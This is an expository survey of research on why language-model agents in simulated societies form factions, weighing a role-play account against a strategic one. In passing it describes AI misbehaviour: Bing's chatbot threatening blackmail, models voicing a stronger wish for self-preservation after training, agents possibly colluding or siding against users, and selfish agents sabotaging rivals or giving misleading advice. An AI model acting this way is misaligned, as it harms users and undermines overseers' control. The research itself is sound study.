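# Role-play or strategy: why language-model agents form factions in simulated societies

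## Agent societies, factions and the question about them

An agent society is a group of language-model agents that share a simulated world, remember what happens there and interact over many steps. Researchers build such societies to study collective behaviour and to test social policies without experimenting on people. The agents often form pairs, alliances and rival camps, and there are two main accounts of why. The role-play account holds that the model is continuing a story in which factions are a likely next development, because the prompts describe characters and the training text is full of characters who take sides. The strategic account holds that agents form factions because membership serves their payoffs, meaning what they gain or lose in points, credits or survival, and that different payoffs would produce different factions.

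### How an agent society works

A language model takes in text and returns text, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in code that writes the prompt, carries out the model's choice and stores the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness.

Several later societies are adapted from Smallville, the cartoon town of 25 inhabitants that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built in *Generative Agents*. Each inhabitant starts as a one-paragraph persona prompt. John Lin's prompt describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The harness splits the paragraph into phrases and stores each one as a memory, so some friendships are recorded before the simulation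 starts.

From then on the harness adds a line to memory for everything the agent does or sees. The full record soon outgrows what a prompt can hold, and the harness selects from it by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1 after scaling. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the memory. For importance, the model rates each event from 1 to 10 (cleaning a room gets 2, asking a crush out gets 8). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The highest-scoring memories go into the next prompt. Two or three times a game day, the model also draws general conclusions from recent events, and the harness stores these "reflections" as memories. Reflections can change whom an agent prefers. When the researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a student, to pick one acquaintance to spend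 an hour with, the version without reflections chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often, while the version with them chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

The agents affect one another because one agent's output becomes part of another's input. For example, when John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the harness gives the model John's persona, the relevant memories and this observation, and the model has John ask how Eddy's music composition is going. That question enters Eddy's prompt as an event. The model writes Eddy's answer from Eddy's persona and memories, and the answer enters John's prompt. Both agents store the exchange, so what one said can resurface days later as a remembered fact. Compliments spread this way, and accusations would too. Park and colleagues note that describing agents as doing things is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

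Smallville's agents describe their actions freely, whereas *TerraLingua* (Paolo et al., 2026) gives its agents a fixed menu. The agents live in a grid world. At each step, the prompt lists the rules, then the agent's surroundings, energy, remaining lifespan, personality traits, possessions, incoming messages and a short note the agent wrote to itself in the previous step. The model picks one of at most ten actions, such as moving, giving energy to a neighbour or taking energy from one, and may add a message to everyone nearby.

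### From Smallville to the societies of 2026

Smallville ran for two game days on an early ChatGPT model. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve other agents heard about it and five came. The share of agent pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Some of this behavior followed from the personas the researchers had written. Maria, for example, invited Klaus to the party, and her persona already included a crush on him. The agents were also implausibly agreeable. Isabella seldom turned down a suggestion, even when it did not fit her character. Park and colleagues tentatively attributed this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

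*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the developer Altera, studied groups of between ten and more than a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. Its harness runs several modules at once, including one that tracks how other agents feel. In a small test, a chef agent with a limited supply of food gave it to the characters who, in the agent's estimate, valued the chef most. In a larger test, 30 agents with identical personalities settled within 20 minutes into lasting roles such as farmer, miner and guard. Altera then changed only the village's goal, leaving the rules of Minecraft the same. Villages with a martial goal produced scouts and strategists, and villages with an artistic goal produced curators and collectors. Changing the words was therefore enough to change the social structure. This result is hard to interpret, though, because a goal both sets a scene and tells the agents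 what counts as success.

Two further experiments came closer to politics. In one, 25 agents paid about 20% of their possessions in tax, as their constitution required, while three others campaigned against taxation. The voters cut the rate to between 5 and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the experimenters froze the constitution, payments did not change. The other was a single run with 500 agents, in which 20 priests were prompted to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. Altera counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a full convert, so the count doesn't show whether believers treated one another any better. Farmers, guards and religions are common in the text that models train on, and van Duijn and colleagues caution that agents may have retrieved these patterns from training rather than working them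 out among themselves. Altera lists a similar limitation.

Later societies differ widely in what is at stake. *Infected Smallville* (2025) rebuilt the town on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and added the threat of disease. Agents in TerraLingua can starve. *OpenLife* (2026) placed six agents, running on several different models, in a world where they had almost no way to earn, and they still drifted into distinct social roles. *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed in *Conversable Complexity* (2026), put six agents with persistent memory and external tools on isolated virtual machines. The AI Village grew from four agents to 27, which now run for eight hours a day on goals such as opening merchandise stores. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026) considers it closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026),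 Emergence AI's Emergence World consisted of five towns that differed only in the underlying model.

Nearly all of these results are hard to generalise from, because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different histories. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) treat findings from a single run as anecdotes. They ran one society of 50 agents ten times from the same start, with no goals and no points to win. Each time, the agents interacted widely at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Some pairs recurred across runs more often than expected by chance.

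### Factions and coalitions

A faction is a subgroup whose members favour one another over outsiders across repeated decisions. In game theory, a coalition is a set of agents that act together for a joint gain.

A group can be a faction without being a coalition, or the reverse. If four agents pass the same five units of energy around among themselves and refuse any to strangers, they are a faction, but the group gains nothing because each gift only moves energy from one member to another. Two agents who rob each other at every opportunity can still form a coalition, without any loyalty, by voting together once to lower a tax they both pay. Many groups fit both definitions, which makes it easy to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the gain explains the loyalty.

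Software that searches simulation records for groups may find something other than factions. Paolo and colleagues weight the links between agents by type of interaction: 0.1 for seeing each other, 0.5 for a message, 1 for a gift of energy, minus 1 for a theft, 5 for exchanging a written object, and 10 for parent and child. They drop the minus signs before looking for communities, so a thief and its victim count as connected. The same records contain somewhat better evidence of separate camps. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a given written object from that community, compared with 6% of the agents outside it. But agents can only read what is close to them, and reading a neighbour's notes doesn't show that an agent favours that neighbour.

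### What an alliance pays

Game theory gives precise conditions under which joining forces is worthwhile. Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose whether to ally with the other or stay alone. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B allies | B stays alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A allies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A stays alone** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. If B allies, A gets 4 by allying and 3 by staying alone, so A's best response is to ally. If B stays alone, A gets 0 by allying and 2 by staying alone, so A's best response is to stay alone. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the other's. This table has two equilibria, one in which both agents ally and one in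 which both stay alone.

If the payoff for staying alone against a willing ally rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because allies have become easy to rob, staying alone becomes the best response to an ally (5 beats 4) as well as to a loner (2 beats 0). The only equilibrium is then for both agents to stay alone and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they could have had together. If the story stays the same, an agent that acts on payoffs should stop allying in a single encounter, while an agent that is continuing a tale about two old friends should carry on as before.

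The original table also contains a complication. With two equilibria, the payoffs do not settle which one the agents will reach, and a story about friendship might tip them towards the better one. Even a thoroughly strategic agent could respond to the story there. (Larger coalitions raise the further problem of stability, since some members may do better by leaving.)

An experimenter who has written a payoff table can change a number and see what happens. An open-ended simulation has no single task and no such table. The difference is one of degree, because TerraLingua does fix some consequences of individual acts. Every step uses energy, food restores it, and an agent with none left dies. But no rule sets the value of an alliance, which depends on how much food the partners will share, how many thefts they will deter and how long they will live. All of these depend on what the model writes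 for every other agent nearby.

We also can't assume that agents pursue what their world rewards. Altera concedes in *Project Sid* that its agents lack robust drives such as survival. In TerraLingua, a prompt that encouraged creativity led agents to write a great deal and neglect gathering food. Over five runs with each prompt, their populations died out after 108 steps on average, compared with 1,671 under the standard prompt and the same physical rules. The agents neglected food even though they could die, so treating survival as the payoff in such a world is a guess about what they pursue.

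### The question

Early in one TerraLingua run, an agent with the name being11 took energy from its neighbour being14. Being14 took energy back, announced that it would defend itself, and threatened countermeasures as being11 moved away. Retaliation deters thieves, so the episode fits the strategic account. It is also how a story about a theft usually continues. Rivalries and alliances over hundreds of steps have the same ambiguity, and longer observation of the same run will not remove it. Two counterfactual questions can:

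- If the payoffs had been different and the story the same, would the factions have changed?
- If the story had been different and the payoffs the same, would the factions have changed?

The story includes the personas, the names, the setting and the prompt's description of the situation. A yes to the first question and a no to the second favours the strategic account, and the opposite pattern favours role-play. Two yeses mean that both matter, and the next step is to measure how much. Two noes suggest another cause, such as a habit that the model carries into almost any prompt. A result counts as changed only if it differs from the unaltered society's results by more than unaltered reruns differ among themselves.

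The answer affects which measures we would expect to prevent factions. For example, the operator of a marketplace where agents trade may want to prevent a cartel. If agents form factions to increase their payoffs, new fees and penalties should work, and rewriting the agents' job descriptions will do little. If they form factions because they are acting out a story, the operator should start with the job descriptions.

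The question matters to social scientists because it affects whether simulation is a valid research method. Researchers have used AgentSociety, a simulation with more than 10,000 agents, to study polarisation and universal basic income. A basic income works largely by changing what people gain from their choices. Agents that do not respond to payoffs cannot forecast its effects, however lifelike their conversation, and may only reproduce what people have already written about the subject. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend using such simulations to generate hypotheses and run pre-tests before field experiments.

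The two accounts also imply different dangers. Strategic factions would be a risk in any deployment where agents benefit from colluding, even one with plain office agents that have no persona, and higher stakes would make them more likely. Developers would guard against them mainly through incentives and audits. Role-play factions would need a cue, but a stray message or a colourful job title might be enough, and agents could then take sides against their users with nothing to gain. Developers would guard against this mainly by controlling the text that agents read.

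## The case that factions are role-play

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software then draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that this process is best understood as role-play. If the prompt describes a character, the most plausible continuation is what that character would say.

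Language models are trained on novels, screenplays, biographies and newspaper articles, which contain many familiar characters and plots. One such plot is the love triangle, so a model with a suitable prompt will begin to play the rejected lover. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and declared its love for another, and Shanahan and colleagues interpret such episodes as role-play too. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that although a character can have ambitions and enemies, the model has none and doesn't play the character to serve a hidden aim of its own.

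"Role play with large language models" also argues that the model does not settle on a character in advance. When a chatbot plays twenty questions, it doesn't pick an object at the start but only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. A user who regenerates the final reply may get a different object that fits just as well. By analogy, an agent in a simulated town would start without settled loyalties, because its opening prompt fits many characters. Each line the model writes rules some of them out.

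### How a feud could grow without a motive

In a hypothetical town, Vera's persona prompt calls her an ambitious deputy who has spent years in Oskar's shadow. It is winter, food is short, and the mayor's office is vacant. Every day the harness prompts each agent to label its neighbours as allies, neutrals or rivals, and then to act.

In most stories that begin this way, the deputy and the older man do not become friends, so the model is likely to label Oskar a "rival" before he has done anything. The menu makes this more likely because it makes the model sort the neighbours into sides, which it might not otherwise have done. Once Vera's prompt contains the word "rival", an accusation becomes a plausible next event. If the probability of an accusation is only 20% a day, the probability of at least one in ten days is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

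The harness stores the accusation in both agents' memories. If it selects memories partly by importance, as Smallville's did, a public quarrel will return in later prompts more often than a conversation about breakfast. Oskar's prompt now describes a man whom a colleague has accused in public, and in most stories such a man answers back. His reply then enters Vera's prompt. The other townspeople see the quarrel and choose from the same menu. An agent whose persona mentions an old friendship with Oskar will most plausibly stand by him, and Vera's friends by her. After a few rounds the town has two factions, whose members favour one another over outsiders.

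No agent has compared outcomes. The same words would make the same feud likely even if the mayor's office carried no powers and the winter had no effect on anyone's food supply.

Shanahan and colleagues confine the theory to base models, which have learned only to predict text, and say the effect of further training by reinforcement learning is unclear. This limit matters because the agents in most simulated societies run on models that have had such training. The training does not simply erase the characters, since Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments in which some forms of it made models express a stronger wish for self-preservation. They also warn that calling behavior "role-play" does not make it harmless, because an agent with access to a bank account can cause a real loss while playing a part.

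### Recall of published experiments

The training text also includes social science that describes how groups behave in experiments, so a model could reproduce a textbook result instead of a plot from a novel. This possibility led to a dispute over a study of conventions.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a naming game played by 24 agents. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions. The prompt described a single partner, never mentioned a population and offered no reward for agreement across the group. With all four models tested, the whole population still settled on one letter, by about the fifteenth round in three of the four. Populations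 of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter.

The choice of letter depended partly on the interactions. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 showed no significant preference in their first interaction, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By the third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time, and the populations tended to end on M. The researchers also introduced committed agents who always used the losing letter. These could overturn an established convention, but they had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter.

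Although a shared letter is not a faction, reports of factions often rest on the same inference: if nobody programmed a pattern, the agents' interaction must have produced it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reject this inference. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the group would converge. The agents may therefore have acted out a result they already knew, and an observer could not distinguish this from agents working out a convention for themselves.

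Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model can recognise its structure beneath unfamiliar symbols. They would want a completely new game or strict control over the training data. They also object that the simulation's code makes an agent keep the last word it matched on, so further matches are trivial. They acknowledge a parallel in humans, since economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people do.

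Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the rule about matched words as a standard part of the naming game. They argue that the rule explains how two agents come to agree, but not how a whole population does. When they asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. The models recommended sticking with the first successful choice, which would obstruct a group-wide convention because different pairs would settle on different letters. If the agents were following a script with a fixed ending, committed minorities could not have changed it. They concede that leakage may distort results in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. In informal tests, most models said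 they had based their choices in that game on the existing literature.

The reply convincingly counters the idea that agents recite the course of a known experiment, because no publication says that M should beat Q. It is less convincing against the idea that they picked up a local habit from text. In the detailed data for Llama 3.1, agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. An agent might do that because it had read about coordination or just to earn points. The naming game rewards agents for doing what the literature describes, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

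Telling recall from strategy requires a game in which the published result is no longer the best choice. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the ultimatum game so that a player who refused an offer received 40 points out of 100, which made it sensible to refuse anything lower. Of twelve open-weight models, only one set its threshold at 40, and it was the only one with reasoning training. Another, Qwen3-32B, began to refuse offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37. People tend to refuse offers below a third of the total, and the model's cut-off was close to that, which looks like recall. Most of the others fit neither account well. One accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. All twelve models were small by the standards of 2026, so these failures are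 weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

Bin Tareaf's naming game gives the reply some support. The agents at first agreed with almost no negotiation, partly because they all saw the names in the same order. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of eight models still converged in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.

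### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) extends the criticism from one experiment to the whole field by auditing 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The letters of PIMMUR stand for the audit's six criteria. The table gives the share of studies that met each one, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

| Criterion | What it requires | All studies | Open-ended societies |
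|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, traits or role | 85.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics supplied by the researcher | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% | 100% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot infer what the experiment is about | 37.7% | 87.5% |
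| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | 36.1% | 0% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria. To measure unawareness, the auditors gave each study's prompts to six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer the study's purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier pilot, older models were right in 50.8%. This suggests that better models recognise more experiments, although the pilot covered only 39 papers.

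The same six models judged whether the prompts steered agents towards the result, and they flagged 50.6% of them. This second figure is much less reliable, since GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. When the auditors compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, agreement averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often counted personality traits as steering, whereas the human judges accepted them as a normal part of a varied population. The models' stricter view has some merit for the role-play account, since a trait like Vera's ambition may be enough to cause a feud.

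The auditors then reran five published experiments after correcting the faults they had found. The experiment closest to factions concerned social balance, the theory that relations among three people tend towards patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The original prompts told three agents who was friend or enemy to whom, then asked each for a positive or negative opinion of the others. The groups ended in balance 60.7% of the time. In the corrected version, the agents had distinct personalities and had to work out the relations from conversation, and the figure fell to 34.4%.

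In the transcripts, agents often cited balance theory by name while deciding whom to like when the purpose was obvious. In the new version, an agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both. A textbook pattern of alliance weakened along with the cue for it, as the role-play account predicts. But the new version also hid the relations between agents, and an agent cannot side with its enemy's enemy without knowing who that is, whatever its reasons for taking sides. The largest fall, 26 percentage points, came with the change that hid these relations.

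The other four reruns had mixed results:

- **Fake news.** The original prompt told 30 agents to show confirmation bias, as humans do. Without that instruction, the share who ended up believing a false story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%.
- **The telephone game.** Fifteen agents passed on a message, originally with an instruction to be as accurate as possible. When the auditors removed it, the meaning decayed faster. The decay did not differ significantly from that among agents told to be inaccurate.
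- **Herd behaviour.** The original prompt told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer. When the agent had to learn this by talking to them, it followed the crowd less, and in some configurations the effect vanished.
- **Network growth.** Newcomers to a network originally saw how many friends each member had, and a few popular agents collected many of the ties. The auditors hid the numbers and let newcomers talk to everyone. The same kind of unequal network still formed.

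The audit's summary, that reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse", is somewhat too strong, since social balance and belief in fake news each fell by a little over two fifths, and the unequal network remained. The telephone game comes closest to a reversal, because the reported accuracy had come from the instruction. The reruns also used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, while the recognition test used models from 2026, so a high recognition rate among the newer models does not show what the agents in the original experiments recognised.

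Open-ended societies stand out in the audit. It includes ten studies of them, and the percentages imply that the auditors could judge the prompts of eight. Seven of the eight passed the test of unawareness, but only three passed the test of minimal control. Recall of a particular experiment is therefore a poor explanation for factions in such a society, since a town of people going about their lives doesn't resemble any one experiment. Steering is a better explanation, as with Maria's crush in Smallville. *Form Without Function* (2026) points out that simulated environments generally supply the goals, memory and social context that elicit social behaviour. But eight studies is a small sample, and the judges looked for steering towards each study's stated goal, which may not have involved factions. The score of zero for realism matters less here, because it would undermine a claim about people,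 whereas the audit explicitly excludes studies that ask only how machines behave.

### Whether recognition and steering are causes

A model can recognise an experiment without this affecting what it does. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that two models usually identified the Trust Game, in which one player sends money that another may return, but failed to reproduce how people play it. It also reports that one of the models reproduced the human result of a different study without identifying the source.

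*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) came close to varying recognition directly to test whether it has an effect. It used the Asch conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of a line after several others have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. When the prompt presented the task as routine and gave no persona, none of three models conformed meaningfully, even on the textbook version. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, one model, gpt-oss-120B, conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes after first stating the correct answer. On an equivalent task with invented symbols, it conformed 39.2% of the time when the experiment was named. The other two, both Llama models, stayed near zero with or without the name. But when the prompt named the experiment and also described the agent as warm and cooperative, the larger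 Llama model conformed 46.2% of the time on the textbook task and only 3.8% on the invented one, a gap that would be expected if the model were recalling the specific experiment.

Bose's result shows that an explicit label can produce a famous social effect in at least one model. It is weaker evidence that leakage explains factions, because prompts for open-ended societies seldom name a theory, and the textbook task had almost no effect without the label. The label may also have worked as an instruction to behave like an Asch participant. Finally, the experiment tested single agents with scripted peers, so it doesn't show what happens when agents build up a history together.

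Steering raises a different problem, because a prompt can steer a strategic agent too. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner got 5, and the partner got 0. Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round until Bin Tareaf gave the agents a self-interested persona, after which they never cooperated, although the payoffs were the same. This looks like role-play, since selfish characters betray people in stories, but it could also be strategy. The persona told the agents what to care about, and betrayal is the best response in any single round for an agent that cares only about its own points.

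Vera's ambition can also be read in two ways. It makes her a familiar character, and it gives her a goal that she might advance by discrediting Oskar. Showing that a persona changed the factions is therefore not enough to establish role-play. A better test would change the story but keep the agents' goals the same. This would isolate what researchers call a narrative prior, a tendency that the story triggers regardless of how the decision is structured.

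The role-play theory of factions could also become too broad to test. A model can play a calculating diplomat who changes allies whenever the rewards change, and Shanahan and colleagues could still describe this as role-play. On that reading, no pattern of alliances would count against the theory. To be testable, the theory has to be narrowed to the claim that the story determines who sides with whom when the story and the payoffs favor different alliances.

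*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes testing claims of this kind by measuring the effects of interventions across several models and wordings. If the role-play account is right about the imagined town, Vera should still denounce Oskar when the mayor's office is made worthless and the prompts otherwise stay the same. If her persona instead made her his devoted sister, the feud should not start, even with the office as valuable as before.

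## The case that factions are strategic

The strategic account predicts the opposite for Vera. Once the mayor's office is worthless, she gains nothing by denouncing Oskar, so the feud should fade. If she needs his help to get through the winter, she should seek it, no matter how long he has overshadowed her. In general, an agent joins an alliance when membership benefits it more than the alternatives, stays while that remains true, and leaves when it has a better option.

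Agents need not be selfish or short-sighted to form factions strategically. The prompt sets the goal, which may be the welfare of a whole town, and the model works out which partners would help achieve it. A patient agent may also accept a loss now to improve a partner's behavior later. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes similar patience in pricing agents, which may pass up a profitable price cut because they expect it to lower a rival's future prices. When the same players meet repeatedly, many outcomes are often possible, and the payoffs do not determine which one they will reach, as with the two equilibria in the alliance table. The strategic account therefore predicts that factions will respond to payoffs, but only sometimes predicts which factions will form.

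### Hedonic games and stable alliances

A hedonic game is a model of alliance-building in which each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and cares only about who is in its own. Suppose Vera and Oskar have a neighbour, Petra, and the food each of the three gets depends on their group.

| Group | Food per member per day |
|---|---|
| Vera and Petra | 4 |
| All three | 3 |
| Anyone alone | 2 |
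| Oskar with either Vera or Petra | 1 |

An arrangement is Nash-stable if no single agent would prefer to move to another existing group or go off alone. The group of three is Nash-stable because anyone who leaves alone drops from 3 to 2. An arrangement is core-stable if it has no blocking coalition, which is a set of agents who would all gain by leaving together. The group of three is not core-stable, because Vera and Petra would each get 4 if they left together.

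Once the two women have left, Oskar would want to follow them, because he would get 3 instead of 2. The split is therefore not Nash stable, since Nash stability assumes that nobody can keep him out. But Vera and Petra have a reason to refuse him, because each would get one unit less if he rejoined them. The split does meet a weaker condition, individual stability, under which a move counts only if it leaves nobody in the receiving group worse off. The payoffs in the table are enough to explain why two agents shut out a third.

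If bandits arrive and a pair can no longer guard its store, the 4 might fall to 2. Vera and Petra would then do better with Oskar than without him. The strategic account predicts that they will take him back, even though no persona has changed.

Some games have no Nash-stable arrangement. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a strong agent that earns 0.85 alone and a weak one that earns 0.25 alone, while together they earn about 0.32 each. The weak agent always gains by joining the strong one, which always gains by leaving. Constant side-switching is therefore not evidence that agents are ignoring their payoffs.

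### A test with six agents

In April 2026 Guo and colleagues published an experiment in which six agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. Each had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A team of n members was worth

value = average of the team's best score in each skill − 0.15 × n¹·³

and the members shared the value equally. The first term rewards teams whose members have different strengths. The second is the cost of coordination, which grows faster than the team.

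In each round the agents considered whether to stay or move, and one of them could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers' own procedure, Coalition-of-Thought, took an agent through five steps:

1. List the skills of the members of each team.
2. Look for gaps and overlaps.
3. Estimate how well each team would perform.
4. Assess the cost of coordination.
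5. State a preference, based on the expected value per member.

At the end of each episode, the researchers asked every agent whether it would rather be on any other team or alone. They counted the episode as Nash-stable if no agent wanted to move. They ran 400 episodes with each method.

| Method | Nash-stable episodes | Same preference when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | – |
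| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Greedy rule (take the highest immediate share) | 52.1% | 71% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% |

The winning prompt contains much of the reasoning that the strategic account attributes to the agents. The direct question better indicates what they would do without help, and it produced stable teams less often than the greedy rule did. Even the direct question makes an agent compare teams, which an agent in an open-ended town might never do. The experiment therefore shows that these models could settle on coalitions when a prompt led them through the comparison, but not whether they would make that comparison unprompted.

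A larger problem is that the test measured whether agents preferred their teams, not whether they gained from them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that consistently prefers a poor team still adds to stability. Under their formula, the published skill scores imply that each agent would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in any pair, and even less in larger teams. Yet under Coalition-of-Thought the average team had 2.1 members. In one episode that the researchers present as a success, a GPT-4 agent joined two others because its mathematics would complement their factual knowledge. By the formula, the move cut its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

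The agents may have misjudged the cost, since the published prompt asks them to assess it without giving them the formula. Or they may have followed the common idea that people with different talents make a good team, regardless of the payoff. Another test is more favourable to the strategic account. When the researchers raised the multiplier in the cost term from 0.10 to 0.20, the average team shrank from 2.4 members to 1.8, as expected if the agents were acting strategically. However, working alone gave the highest payoff at both settings, and if the prompt gave no costs, it is unclear what the agents were responding to.

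### Attacks and gifts in survival worlds

Simulated worlds with scarce resources come closer to the societies in question, because nobody asks the agents to evaluate coalitions. Sugarscape, a classic simulation from the 1990s, is a grid on which agents gather sugar and die when they run out. *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt it with 50 GPT-4o-mini agents and ran it 135 times, for up to 200 steps each. Agents could attack their neighbours; the loser died and the winner took all its sugar. The agent with more sugar almost always won, but agents could not see how much their neighbours had, and the prompt did not explain what decided a fight.

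Agents still attacked more often when the odds were good. Those more than 100 units richer than their neighbour attacked at 2.6% of opportunities, compared with 0.8% for those slightly poorer. The rate rose again, to 1.5%, among agents more than 100 units poorer, which the researchers interpret as desperation. The researchers also calculated, with full knowledge of both agents' reserves, when an attack was worth more than gathering sugar. Agents attacked at 1.41% of opportunities when an attack was worth more and at 1.03% when it was not.

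Moroni and colleagues suggest that the agents were somehow estimating their neighbours' strength. A simpler explanation is that agents attacked when their own reserves were high. A rich agent is usually richer than its neighbours, so this habit would produce much of the same pattern without any estimate of the victim's strength. It would still be a response to the agent's circumstances, but a cruder one.

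The study also directly compares payoffs with a prompted reason for hostility. Each agent carried a "gene", a number between −1 and 1 that it passed to its offspring, and the prompt stated that a greater difference between two agents' genes made them more aggressive towards each other. The agents could have formed factions on this basis, but the difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks. That counts against the idea that any cue for hostility will produce factions, though a decimal number is a weak cue compared with Vera's years of resentment.

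Another result fits neither account. Agents attacked neighbours with genes near −1 at 2.01% of opportunities and those near +1 at 1.35%, a wider gap than between good and bad opportunities. The strongly negative neighbours were also among the hardest to beat. Moroni and colleagues suspect that the model associates negative numbers with threat. All these rates are low, perhaps partly because of the model. The paper cites an earlier Sugarscape simulation in which the strongest models attacked more than 80% of the time under extreme scarcity, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

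Gifts are closer to alliance than attacks are. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli studied gifts in *The Energy Society* (July 2026) with five small models, the largest with nine billion parameters. Agents used energy for every token they wrote, and larger models used more per token. Agents gained energy by answering exam questions and shut down when they had none left, unless another agent donated some. The researchers ran 30 rounds with five random seeds and varied one sentence of the prompt, which told agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total.

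With the selfish goal, no agent donated in the main experiment. With the shared goal, one small model, Gemma4-E4B, donated in 29% of its actions, and three others did so in between 3% and 13% of theirs. Nearly all the gifts went to the two largest models, which kept running out. Hansen and colleagues then removed the extra charge for size, so every model paid the same low price per token. No agent shut down, and none donated under either goal.

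This behavior fits the strategic account only superficially. Agents helped when their goal seemed to call for it and stopped when it didn't, but reviving the two largest models reduced the group's total energy, because under the shared goal those models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent. Gemma, which never shut down under the selfish goal, did so in two of the five runs under the shared one. An agent calculating the total should have left the large models switched off; rescuing them is what an agent playing a loyal comrade would do. The change of goal is also ambiguous in the same way as the village goals in Project Sid.

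The selfish agents' behavior fits strategy rather better. They could spend 10 energy to sabotage a job so that it gave no reward, but they then couldn't work that day. Only one agent did this, four times in all. Agents could hinder rivals while giving up less, through the advice that each agent gave the others before choosing a job. Selfish agents more often advised several others to take the same job, which would have forced those agents to split the reward. These patterns need further testing because there were only five seeds and the runs differed widely.

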